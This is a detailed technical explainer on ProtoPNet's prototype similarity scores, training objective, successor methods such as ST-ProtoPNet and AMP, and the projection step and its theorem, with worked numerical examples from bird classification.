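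*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) presents the two expressions as the same function and uses the preprint's form because it has a smaller rounding error. For 32-bit numbers and squared distances between 1 and 10, its mean squared rounding error was about 27 per cent lower. Both forms' errors are around 10⁻¹⁵, too small to change a classification.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, print the score formula with the plain distance instead of its square. A patch at distance 0.1 from a prototype scores 2.40 with that formula and 4.61 with the squared distance, which the official code uses.

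The table also shows that the score is much more sensitive to distance near the prototype than far from it. At squared distances between about 0.001 and 0.1, the score is close to $-\log d^2$, so each tenfold drop in squared distance adds roughly 2.3 points. Far from the prototype, the score is close to $1/d^2$ and approaches zero. The slope at a squared distance of 0.01 is about 2,000 times as steep as at 4. A few very close matches can therefore decide a class's total, since one prototype with a patch at 0.001 adds about as much as ten prototypes whose nearest patches are at 1.

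This shape corrects a weakness of the 2017 network, which recognised a 6 mainly by its distance from other digits. In ProtoPNet, a prototype that resembles nothing in the image scores close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to any class's logit. A high logit for a class has to come from close matches with prototypes that have positive weights for that class.

The flat tail may make ProtoPNet less robust. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) compared seven similarity measures, including ProtoPNet's. Most of the distance-based ones performed very similarly in accuracy and in two measures of explanation quality, but they differed in robustness. The most robust were those that keep changing as the distance grows, such as the negative of the plain distance, and the paper attributes the difference to the tail. Its models reuse networks that are already trained, so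 the comparison doesn't settle what would happen if ProtoPNet itself learned its features with another measure. Many successors have since moved to cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, found it less sensitive to the choice of training settings.

### A feature map with four cells

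A toy network with *D* = 2 and a 2 by 2 feature map has the prototype (0.5, 0.5) for species A.

| Cell | Latent patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Top right | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| Bottom left | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| Bottom right | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.61 |

The four similarities form the activation map, and the largest, 4.61, is the prototype's similarity score. The top-right and bottom-left patches have equal similarities, even though they lie on opposite sides of the prototype and have little in common. Similarity depends only on a patch's distance from the prototype, so it can't show how the patch differs from the prototype.

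Suppose species B has a single prototype at (0.9, 0.9). Its nearest patch is the bottom-right one, at a squared distance of 0.17, which gives the prototype a score of 1.93. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the logits are 4.61 and 1.93, and softmax gives species A a probability of about 94 per cent.

ProtoPNet's activation map keeps the layout of the photograph, so its upper-left value belongs to the upper-left latent patch. Enlarging the map to 224 by 224 pixels and laying it over the photograph produces a heat map of where the best match lies. Although the heat map looks smooth, it is made from only 49 numbers, so it shows the location only roughly.

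A diagram in the 2019 paper shows typical scores for a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. The prototype for the clay-coloured sparrow's head scores 3.954, and the one for the head of the similar Brewer's sparrow scores 1.447. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

### The woodpecker's scoring sheet

The last layer has a weight for every pair of prototype and species, 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 in total. It has no bias, the constant that many networks add to each sum, so each logit is the sum of the similarity scores multiplied by their weights. If all the similarity scores were zero, every logit would be zero, and each of the 200 species would get a probability of 0.5%.

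Because nothing else enters the sum, a person can write it out as a scoring sheet. Chen and colleagues print two sheets for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one for the correct species and one for the red-cockaded woodpecker. Each sheet shows the three highest-scoring prototypes and the total. Each row contains the photograph with a box around the matching part, the prototype, the training photograph it comes from, the activation map and the arithmetic.

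| Species | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied, total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, total** | | | **16.886** |

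The totals are the logits of the two species. The network correctly chose the red-bellied woodpecker. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a gap of 15.85 points gives odds of nearly 8 million to one between these two species alone. These odds don't measure how often the network is right.

All six weights are close to 1, so nearly all of the difference comes from the similarity scores. Inverting the similarity formula with $\epsilon = 0.0001$ gives squared distances of about 0.0014, 0.012 and 0.021 between the three red-bellied prototypes and their best-matching patches, and about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 for the red-cockaded prototypes. All six are close matches, since the squared distance between two random points in the cube is typically 21. The logarithm spreads these small distances into clearly different scores, which is how the network separates two species that look alike.

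A prototype's weight can substantially change how many points it contributes. In the 2018 preprint's example of a Lincoln's sparrow, the best-matching prototype, for the wing and body, had a similarity score of 3.758 and contributed 3.938 points. The prototype for the head had a similarity score of only 2.282 but contributed 3.101 points, because its weight was about 1.36. The image's total scores were 22.749 for Lincoln's sparrow and 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow.

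The three printed red-bellied rows add up to 16.929 points, about half of that species' total. The other half comes from its seven remaining prototypes and from small contributions by prototypes of other species. A reader who saw only those three rows couldn't conclude that the red-bellied woodpecker must win, even though they happen to add up to slightly more than the red-cockaded woodpecker's complete total. Even if those were the three highest scores of all 2,000 prototypes, each of the other scores could be anywhere between 0 and 3.890. Ten red-cockaded prototypes at 3.890, with weights around 1.07, would give that species about 42 points.

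*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with an algorithm that adds prototypes to the explanation one at a time, in order of their scores. After each addition, it calculates the lowest and highest total that every class could still reach, and it stops when no other class can overtake the predicted one. The number of rows depends on the image, so it can't be fixed beforehand. Chen and colleagues' complete sum has no such gap, but it contains 2,000 products per species, and even the ten own-class rows are a lot to inspect for each of several candidate species.

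A scoring sheet breaks down a wrong classification as exactly as a correct one. In one example from the preprint, the network classified a Wilson's warbler as a prothonotary warbler, which scored 18.698 points against 15.979 for the correct species. The rows show that the bird's wing was close to prothonotary wing prototypes, and that its head scored higher against a prothonotary head than against two of the prototypes for its own species. Someone trying to fix the network can see from the sheet which comparisons went wrong, but not why the backbone placed the head nearer to the wrong species.

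### How this differs from an attention map

Chen and colleagues distinguish ProtoPNet from two other ways of explaining an image classifier. A class activation map is a heat map for one class, covering the whole object. Its value at each cell of the feature map is the dot product of that cell's vector and the class's last-layer weights, which gives the cell's contribution to the logit. Part-attention models single out separate parts, such as the head and the wing. ProtoPNet's activation maps also show where the evidence lies, but each map belongs to a particular prototype, so ProtoPNet can show the highlighted part beside a part of a training photograph.

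If a class activation map highlights a woodpecker's head, the reader learns that the head raised the score for the red-bellied woodpecker but has to guess which property of the head did so. A ProtoPNet explanation pairs the head with that of a particular red-bellied woodpecker, so the reader can judge whether the two are alike. This narrows the possible properties, but the reader still has to guess among them because two heads can resemble each other in colour, pattern, shape or even lighting.

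The arithmetic also differs. A class activation map uses inner products, the sums of products that ordinary filters compute, whereas ProtoPNet uses distances. In the toy feature map, the inner products of the vector (0.5, 0.5) with the four patches are 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. The bottom-right patch (1.0, 0.5) scores highest because its numbers are larger, and the patch nearest to the vector, (0.4, 0.5), scores lowest. A high inner product means that a patch has much of whatever the filter weights positively, whereas a high similarity score based on distance means that the patch is nearly the same as the prototype, which is what the phrase "this looks like that" requires.

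### What a similarity score leaves out

Taking the maximum keeps only the largest value in the activation map and discards its position. A head prototype would get the same score from an equally strong match between the bird's feet as from one at the top of the picture. The score may still reflect some of the layout, because each cell's vector depends on surrounding cells. Chen and colleagues' published sheets also show where each match is, so a person can notice an absurd one, although the logit would not change.

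The score also ignores how many patches match a prototype. In the toy example, it stays at 4.61 if all four patches become (0.4, 0.5). The bag of visual words kept these counts. Losing them is mostly harmless for birds, since a bird has one head, but it matters more where the extent of a pattern is informative. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) describes a later version for mammograms, credited to Barnett and colleagues (2021), that averages the highest 5 per cent of similarities instead of taking the single highest. On a 7 by 7 map, that would be two or three cells. Averaging the two best cells of the toy map gives 3.11 instead of 4.61, so a single close patch no longer suffices for a top score.

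The network does not check whether different prototypes match different parts of the image. It takes each prototype's maximum similarity separately, so several prototypes of one species can draw their scores from the same patch. In the preprint's score sheet for a Baltimore oriole, the two highest-scoring prototypes both represent the golden chest, so the chest is counted twice. A reader who treats each row of the sheet as independent evidence will overestimate how many features support the decision.

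A score of 6.499 means only that some latent patch lies at a squared distance of about 0.0014 from the prototype. It doesn't prove that the two image patches look alike to a person. The network compresses the 3,072 colour values of each 32 by 32 pixel square, together with its surroundings, into as few as 128 numbers, so very different squares can have nearly the same vector. Squares that people find almost identical can also have vectors that are far apart.

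Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated the second case with JPEG compression, which barely changed how the patches looked to people but drastically lowered their similarity scores. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second explanation to ProtoPNet that estimates which visual characteristics mattered for a given score. It gives examples of a related problem, in which different test images scored high on the same prototype for different reasons. A box around two similar-looking heads would not have revealed this. What counts as close in the latent space depends on how training arranges that space.

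## Stage one: learning the features and the prototypes together

In stage one, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. Stage two then replaces each prototype with a real latent patch, and stage three adjusts the last layer alone. Chen and colleagues designed stage one to bring the patches that matter for identifying a species close to that species' prototypes in latent space, and to keep the clusters of different species apart. CUB-200-2011 has only about 30 training photographs per species, so they added rotated, skewed, distorted and mirrored copies until each species had about 1,200, which gave about 240,000 training images in total.

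### The warm-up

Stage one begins with a warm-up that trains only the add-on layers and the prototypes. The backbone starts with useful weights from ImageNet, but the add-on layers and the prototypes start with random values. An image's distance to a random prototype is meaningless, so adjusting the backbone to change that distance could damage good filters for no benefit.

In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues followed ProtoPNet's training procedure for a later network. They set the learning rate, which scales each gradient step, to 0.003 during a five-epoch warm-up. When they began training the backbone too, they gave it a rate of 0.0001 on bird images, 30 times smaller, so that it changed slowly.

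### Why the last layer stays fixed

Throughout stage one, a prototype's last-layer weight is 1 for its own species and −0.5 for each of the other 199.

In the 2017 prototype network, these weights were trainable, and one prototype that looked like a 2 ended up with its strongest link to the digit 7. The same could happen in ProtoPNet if its last layer were trainable at this stage. If a prototype assigned to Lincoln's sparrow responded mostly to Henslow's sparrows, the layer could lower the loss by learning a positive weight from that prototype to Henslow's sparrow, leaving the prototype assigned to the wrong species. With fixed weights, gradient descent can only lower the loss by moving the patches and the prototypes, so a Lincoln's sparrow prototype has to become something that Lincoln's sparrows match and Henslow's sparrows don't.

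Chen and colleagues justify the value −0.5 by its effect on a bad match. If a patch of an image lies close to a prototype of another species, the negative weight lowers the logit of the correct species, and the loss rises. That is true, but the loss would rise without the negative weight too, because the match also adds to the wrong species' logit. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the similarity scores of species $k$'s own prototypes and $T$ the sum over all 2,000 prototypes. The logit of species $k$ is then

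$$S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T$$

Each species' logit is 1.5 times the total score of its own prototypes minus $0.5\,T$, where $T$ is the total score of all prototypes. The $0.5\,T$ doesn't affect the softmax probabilities because it is the same for every species, so in stage one the weights 1 and −0.5 produce exactly the same probabilities as 1.5 and 0. The network separates species through the fixed link between each prototype and its species, and the −0.5 only makes softmax steeper. The negative weights start to matter in stage three, when training can change each one separately.

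### The objective

Stage one minimises a sum of three terms over the prototypes and the weights of the convolutional layers:

$$\text{CrossEntropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The cross-entropy penalises misclassification, as in the 2017 network. The cluster cost and the separation cost are

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{\tilde z \in \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \|\tilde z - p_j\|_2^2$$

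$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{\tilde z \in \text{patches}(f(x_i))} \|\tilde z - p_j\|_2^2$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its species and $P_{y_i}$ the set of prototypes of that species.

The cluster cost is the average, over the training images, of the smallest squared distance between any of an image's 49 latent patches and any of the ten prototypes of its species. Each image has 490 such distances. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with the 1,990 prototypes of all other species, which give 97,510 distances per image. Minimising it therefore makes those smallest distances larger.

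The cluster cost is low when the minimum distance is small, which takes only one patch of the image lying near one prototype of the image's species. The other 48 patches can show anything, including leaves and sky. The separation cost is low when the minimum distance is large, which requires every patch of the image to be far from every prototype of every other species.

Chen and colleagues call the separation cost new to prototype learning, although learning vector quantization already pushed prototypes away from points of other classes.

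The usual weights are 0.8 for the cluster cost and 0.08 for the separation cost, which Wang and colleagues adopted from ProtoPNet and its successors. Moffett and colleagues describe networks of this family as hard to train and highly sensitive to such settings.

Suppose there are only two species with one prototype each, and an image is at a squared distance of 0.01 from its own species' prototype and 0.32 from the other's. The similarity scores are 4.61 and 1.42. The logits are 4.61 − 0.71 = 3.90 for the correct species and 1.42 − 2.30 = −0.89 for the other one. Softmax gives the correct species a probability of 99.2 per cent.

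| Term | Value for this image | Weight | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0083 | 1 | 0.0083 |
| Cluster cost | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0080 |
| Separation cost | −0.32 | 0.08 | −0.0256 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.0093** |

A negative total does no harm, because gradient descent depends only on how the loss changes.

ProtoPNet lacks the decoder that kept all codes and prototypes from coinciding in the 2017 network, but its separation cost and cross-entropy have the same effect. If all patches and prototypes coincided, the cluster cost would be 0, its best possible value, but the separation cost would also be 0, its worst. All 200 logits would be equal, so the cross-entropy would be log 200, or about 5.3.

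The stage-one objective has no term that favours ten different prototypes of a species over ten copies of one. Suppose that all ten sit at one point and that every photograph of the species has a patch exactly there. The cluster cost is then 0, and each prototype gets the maximum score of 9.21. If the points of different species are far apart, the separation cost and the cross-entropy are also low.

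The labels also describe whole images, so the objective can merge parts that a person would keep apart. *PIP-Net* (2023) gives the example of clip-art scenes in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network trained on the class labels could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog.

### Which prototypes an image moves

For each image, the cluster cost moves only the nearest own-species prototype and the separation cost moves only the nearest other-species prototype, because the minima discard all other pairs of prototype and patch. The gradient of a squared distance has a magnitude of twice the distance and points along the line between the two points. In the worked example, the distances are 0.1 and 0.57, so the cluster cost pulls its prototype towards the nearest patch with a strength of 0.8 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.16, and the separation cost pushes its prototype away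 from the nearest patch with a strength of 0.08 × 2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.09. Each patch moves in the opposite direction to its prototype, and the gradient passes from the patches into the convolutional layers.

The cross-entropy affects all 2,000 prototypes, because every similarity score enters the logits. It affects each prototype only through the best-matching patch, since taking the maximum discards the rest. Its gradient on a prototype depends on the error in the probability of that prototype's species, so the gradient is almost zero when the network is already sure of the right answer. The gradient also depends on the slope of the similarity formula, which is close to zero at large distances. At a squared distance of 20, roughly that between two random points in a 128-dimensional unit cube, the cross-entropy gradient on a prototype has a magnitude of at most 0.03. The cluster cost would give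 a gradient of magnitude 7.2, but only if the prototype were the nearest of its species.

The cluster cost therefore does not move a prototype that is never the nearest one to any image of its species. If that prototype starts far from every patch, the cross-entropy barely moves it either. The prototype that was nearest at first moves closer and tends to stay nearest. The 2017 loss avoided this through its term $R_1$, which has no counterpart in ProtoPNet's objective. Such a prototype may stay where it is until projection moves it onto a real patch, however far away that patch is.

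### Prototypes far from the boundary

Wang and colleagues argue that the cluster and separation costs together put the prototypes in the wrong place, driving those of different classes as far from the class boundary as the class allows. They call these trivial prototypes and compare ProtoPNet with a support vector machine, which also classifies by weighted similarity to a set of training points but uses the hard cases near the boundary.

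A simplified case confirms the direction of this effect. Suppose the patches of species A average 0 on a line and those of species B average 0.9, with equal numbers of each, and hold them still. Each species has one prototype, and the cross-entropy plays no part. The prototype of B comes to rest where the pull from B's patches equals the push from A's patches:

$$0.8\,(p - 0.9) = 0.08\,(p - 0)$$

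The solution is $p = 1$. By the same reasoning, the prototype of A settles at −0.1. At the usual weights, each prototype therefore lies beyond the average of its own species, on the side away from the other species, by a ninth of the gap between the two averages. If the separation weight were as large as the cluster weight, the prototypes would drift apart without limit.

Wang and colleagues tested the claim on a standard toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. With ProtoPNet's losses, the prototypes settled well away from the boundary. Adding a loss term that draws prototypes of different classes together moved them close to the boundary, and they then resembled the points that a support vector machine selected. On photographs, the researchers noticed that some trivial prototypes of the Laysan albatross and the sooty albatross showed the surface of the sea. The sea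 is easy to learn because it distinguishes albatrosses from most other birds, even though it is not part of the bird.

ST-ProtoPNet has two branches on a shared backbone and adds their logits. One branch holds trivial prototypes and the other holds support prototypes, which lie near the boundary. Each branch has its own add-on layers, prototypes and last layer. The support branch uses a closeness loss. For each pair of species, this loss takes the two least similar prototypes, one from each species, and makes them more similar. The trivial branch uses a discrimination loss, which takes the two most similar prototypes instead and makes them less similar. Both branches also have an orthonormality loss, a small penalty that encourages the prototypes within a species to differ from each other.

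The comparison on cropped bird photographs uses the same total of ten prototypes per species. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network | VGG-19 backbone | ResNet-34 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network without prototypes | 74.7 | 82.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| Trivial prototypes only | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Support prototypes only | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| Two trivial branches | 81.8 | 82.7 |
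| Two support branches | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| One branch of each (ST-ProtoPNet) | 83.2 | 83.5 |

The version with only trivial prototypes is already 3.6 to 3.9 points better than ProtoPNet, from which it differs in its similarity measure and additional loss terms. Replacing trivial with support prototypes adds only about half a point, so most of the gain over ProtoPNet has little to do with the boundary. Combining the two kinds beats two branches of the same kind by 0.5 to 1.4 points, so they seem to complement each other.

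Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the supplement to their paper, adding only the closeness loss to the original ProtoPNet with VGG-19. Accuracy rose from 78.2 to 79.7 per cent, and the number of prototypes that pruning removed, which are mostly patches of background, fell from 666 to 409. With the discrimination loss instead, accuracy was 78.6 per cent and pruning removed 701. This is good evidence that prototypes near the boundary fall on the bird more often. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with support vector machines, because a term that makes prototypes of different birds resemble each other would also steer them away from background such as the sea, whatever its effect on the boundary.

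Wang and colleagues report that the second branch adds only marginally to the network's size and training time, because the two branches share the backbone and take turns between mini-batches, but they don't give timings. There is also another weight to tune, on the closeness and discrimination losses. With ResNet-34, accuracy was between 83.0 and 83.5 per cent when this weight was between 0.5 and 5, but fell to 81.8 per cent at 0.01 and at 10.

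The larger drawback is for the person reading the explanation. On uncropped photographs, Wang and colleagues reached their best results with 40 prototypes per species, or 8,000 in total. With VGG-19, this setup scored 80.2 per cent, against 77.6 per cent with ten per species. The support prototypes are also deliberately hard to tell apart. In one example, the nearest neighbour of a Laysan albatross's head was the head of a sooty albatross. Such a prototype may help the network separate two similar species, but "this looks like that" is a less convincing explanation when "that" also looks much like the other species.

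### Ten prototypes for one part

Many researchers have noticed that a species' prototypes often end up as near-duplicates. The Baltimore oriole whose golden chest was counted twice is a mild case. In the extreme case, known as prototype collapse, all the prototypes of a class respond to the same region, so its ten rows on the scoring sheet repeat the same piece of evidence.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that prototypes of the same class become alike because of neural collapse, a pattern in the late phase of training with cross-entropy. By then the network classifies nearly all training images correctly, but the loss is still slightly above zero. Gradient descent can lower it further by making the features within each class more alike and the average features of different classes more distinct. In the limit, the variation within a class disappears.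 Jia and colleagues apply this to the cells of the feature map. If all the cells of a class become the same vector, every prototype of the class has to move to that vector, wherever it started.

The argument probably overstates what happens in ProtoPNet. The cross-entropy gradient passes only through the patch that best matches each prototype, so it doesn't directly push a patch of sky towards the species' average patch. Collapse can also be explained without a late phase of training, because ten identical prototypes already satisfy the stage-one objective. Both mechanisms could operate, but they would cause collapse at different times. Tracking how similar the prototypes became during training could distinguish them, but Jia and colleagues did not do this.

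Their remedy doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Earlier networks, such as TesNet in 2021, added a penalty for similar prototypes within a class, but Jia and colleagues expect the cross-entropy to overpower such a penalty. Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes duplicates impossible by requiring the ten prototypes of a class to be unit vectors at right angles to one another. The set of all such arrangements is called the Stiefel manifold. After each gradient step, the algorithm returns the prototypes to that set, so the loss cannot merge them.

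AMP also changes the score. The logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = \sum_{k} \sigma_{c,k}\ \max_{h,w}\ \left(u_{c,k} \cdot f_{h,w}\right)^2$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is the $k$-th prototype of the class, $f_{h,w}$ is the vector of the cell in row $h$ and column $w$, and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a learned weight that can't be negative. Training lowers each of these weights by a small constant at every step and stops at exactly zero, which switches off prototypes that contribute too little. Most bird photographs ended up activating three prototypes.

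Making prototypes orthogonal doesn't ensure that each one corresponds to a recognisable part. For example, if the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a cell has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the squared dot products are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Rotating both prototypes by 45 degrees gives 0.98 and 0.02, which also add up to 1. With equal weights, the cell's total is the same for every rotation, so classification doesn't favour any one pair. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties. One favours prototypes that respond to a small area, and the other discourages prototypes of the same class from responding to the same area.

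On CUB-200-2011 with a ResNet-50 backbone, the full method reached 88.4 per cent accuracy. Without the right-angle constraint, accuracy fell to 85.2 per cent and the consistency score fell from 76.8 to 65.0. The consistency score measures how reliably a prototype marks the same body part in different images. Removing any other component lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The constraint clearly helps, but this experiment doesn't test whether a fixed constraint beats a penalty, because no reduced version replaced the constraint with a penalty on similar prototypes. TesNet scored 86.2 per cent in the same comparison, but it differs from AMP in other ways too.

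AMP needs a specialised update that restores the right angles in all 200 classes after every step, and its weight penalty and two area penalties each need a setting. Jia and colleagues also used images of 448 by 448 pixels, four times as many pixels as in ProtoPNet's. AMP drops the cluster and separation costs from the objective, and its score no longer measures distance. Lengthening a vector raises its score, and reversing its direction leaves the score unchanged.

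The biggest drawback is that the network cannot use real latent patches as its prototypes, because they are almost never at exact right angles to one another and would break the constraint. Jia and colleagues instead search the training images afterwards for the patch that responds most strongly to each prototype, and show it to the reader. This patch is only the closest available illustration of the vector the network uses, as the decoded pictures were in 2017.

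## Stage two: projecting prototypes onto training patches

At the end of stage one, a ProtoPNet prototype usually matches no training photograph exactly. Stage two overwrites the prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its own species, rather than looking up an illustration for it as AMP does. Chen and colleagues call this step projection, or "push".

### The search

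For a prototype $p_j$ of species $k$, the update is

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \|z - p_j\|_2$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_j$ is the set of all latent patches of all training photographs of species $k$. The arg min returns the patch with the smallest distance, not the distance itself. A species with 30 photographs has 30 × 49, or 1,470, candidate patches, and its ten prototypes all choose from the same candidates. The search goes as follows.

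1. Give every prototype a "best distance so far" of infinity.
2. Run a training photograph through the convolutional layers, without changing their weights, to get its 49 latent patches.
3. Compute the distance from each patch to each of the ten prototypes of the photograph's species.
4. If a distance is smaller than a prototype's best so far, store the distance, the patch's vector, the photograph and the position of the cell.
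5. After the last photograph, overwrite each prototype with its stored vector.

Every prototype is now identical to the vector of one cell in one training photograph, so ProtoPNet can show that photograph and needs no decoder. Another gradient step on the convolutional layers would change the cell's vector, so that it no longer matched the prototype. Stage three avoids this by training only the last layer.

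Searching all possible patches is fast because it resembles what a convolutional network does anyway. Projection computes one distance per patch and prototype and takes the minimum, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer followed by averaging computes one product sum per patch and filter and takes the mean. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) worried about the amount of computation, but Chen and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the two operations have the same time complexity. Projection took them less than 250 seconds for about 6,000 photographs.

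These 6,000 are the original training photographs. *ProtoPNet*, the code package that accompanies Chen, Li and colleagues' paper, searches the cropped originals and skips the 240,000 augmented images used in stage one. At the same speed, searching all the augmented images would take nearly three hours. Using the originals also means that a prototype's picture is a normal photograph, not a skewed or distorted copy. However, the nearest patch may be in one of the distorted copies, and the prototype then has to move a little farther to reach a patch from an original.

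Projection ignores the loss. Each prototype jumps to its nearest candidate whether or not classification suffers.

### Two prototypes on one patch

Several prototypes of a species can have the same nearest patch, and ProtoPNet's projection rule doesn't prevent them from becoming identical. When they do, the scoring sheet counts the same evidence more than once for every photograph. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) describes a variant that has prototypes for broad classes, such as vehicles, as well as for narrow ones, such as ambulances. It uses the same projection rule and acknowledges that several prototypes may be equal afterwards.

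*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* avoids exact duplicates by assigning a prototype the next most similar patch if its most similar patch is already assigned to another prototype. The two prototypes may still be near-duplicates, since the next most similar patch can show the same wing in another photograph.

### Projection in the toy network

In the toy network from the scoring example, species A has a prototype at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the nearest latent patch in A's training photographs is at (0.6, 0.5), a distance of 0.1, and a photograph of species B has a patch at (0.5, 0.45), half as far away. Projection uses only patches from A's training photographs, so it moves the prototype to (0.6, 0.5).

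If the prototype had moved to B's patch, the photograph of B that supplied the patch would match it perfectly and score 9.21 points for species A. The scoring sheet would also show a picture of B as evidence that a bird belongs to A. With the same-class rule, the similarity between B's patch and A's prototype instead falls from 5.95 to 4.39.

Projection also changes the scores of new photographs. The table compares the similarities in the toy feature map before and after the move.

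| Cell | Latent patch | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.4, 0.5) | 4.61 | 3.26 |
| Top right | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| Bottom left | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| Bottom right | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.61 | 1.98 |

The best match is still the top-left patch, but its squared distance has risen from 0.01 to 0.04, and the prototype's score has fallen from 4.61 to 3.26. If B's prototype doesn't move, B's logit stays at 1.93 and the probability of species A drops from about 94 to 79 per cent. A move of 0.1 is tiny compared with the width of the space, but it lowers the score by 1.35 because the score changes fastest close to the prototype.

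### A theorem about unchanged predictions

Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that gives conditions under which projection cannot change a correct prediction. It applies to a single photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection. For each prototype, let $d$ be the distance from the prototype's old position to the photograph's nearest latent patch, and $s$ the distance that projection moves the prototype. The theorem assumes the following.

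- The photograph's nearest patch to each prototype is the same before and after projection.
- Some number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 satisfies two sets of conditions. For each prototype of the correct species, $s \le (\sqrt{1+\delta}-1)\,d$ and $d \le \sqrt{1-\delta}$. For each prototype of any other species, $s \le \theta d - \sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\theta$ is the smaller of $\sqrt{1+\delta}-1$ and $1 - 1/\sqrt{2-\delta}$, and $\epsilon$ is the constant in the similarity formula.
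- Every species has the same number of prototypes, $m'$.
- The last-layer weight is 1 between a prototype and its own species and 0 between a prototype and any other species.

Under these assumptions, the logit of the correct species falls by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

and the logit of any other species rises by at most the same amount. If the correct species leads the runner-up by at least $2\Delta_{\max}$, it therefore still wins after projection.

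The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Let $d'$ be the distance from the same patch to the prototype's new position. It must lie between $d - s$ and $d + s$. The change in the prototype's score splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{d'^2+1}{d'^2+\epsilon} - \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon} \;=\; \log\frac{d'^2+1}{d^2+1} \;+\; \log\frac{d^2+\epsilon}{d'^2+\epsilon}$$

For a prototype of the correct species, this sum has a lower bound. The first part is at least $-\log(d^2+1)$, since $d'^2$ can't be negative. As $d^2$ is at most $1-\delta$, the first part is at least $-\log(2-\delta)$. The limit on $s$ gives $d' \le \sqrt{1+\delta}\,d$, so the second part is at least $-\log(1+\delta)$. Together, the two parts lower the score by at most $\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$.

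For a prototype of another species, the proof bounds the sum from above. The first part is at most $\log(1+\delta)$. The limit on $s$ also keeps $d'$ at or above $d/\sqrt{2-\delta} + \sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the second part is at most $\log(2-\delta)$. Adding these bounds over the $m'$ prototypes of a species gives $\Delta_{\max}$.

### How large a lead the theorem requires

With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is $20\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$. The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ equals 2 at both ends of the allowed range of $\delta$ and peaks at 2.25 when $\delta = 0.5$, so the required lead is always between 13.9 and 16.2 points. The table also gives the largest moves the theorem permits. Its last column shows the lead that a sharper version of the argument, explained below, would require.

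| $\delta$ | Largest move, correct species (share of $d$) | Largest move, other species (share of $d$, before subtracting $\sqrt{\epsilon}$) | Lead required by the theorem | Lead required by the sharper argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 15.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 18.4% | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.75 | 32.3% | 10.6% | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 37.8% | 4.7% | 14.7 | 7.4 |

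The required lead never falls below 13.9, even as the prototypes' movement shrinks toward zero. In the woodpecker example, the red-bellied woodpecker led the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points, which would be enough only for $\delta$ below about 0.3 or above about 0.7. These scores come from a finished network, so they are only a guide to scale, but they suggest that the theorem covers only photographs that the network classifies with a very large margin.

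The theorem also allows only small moves. The best red-bellied prototype in that example was about 0.037 from its matching patch. At $\delta = 0.3$, the theorem would allow it to move by about 0.005.

The lead of 13.9 comes from the proof, not from projection itself. For the correct species, the proof takes $d'$ to be 0 in the first part of the sum and as large as possible in the second, which cannot both be true. Because the score always falls as the distance grows, the worst case is the largest possible $d'$, where the score drops by at most $\log(1+\delta)$. For another species, the worst case is the smallest possible $d'$, which is at least $(1-\theta)d$, and the score rises by at most $-2\log(1-\theta)$. Both limits go to zero as $\delta$ does.

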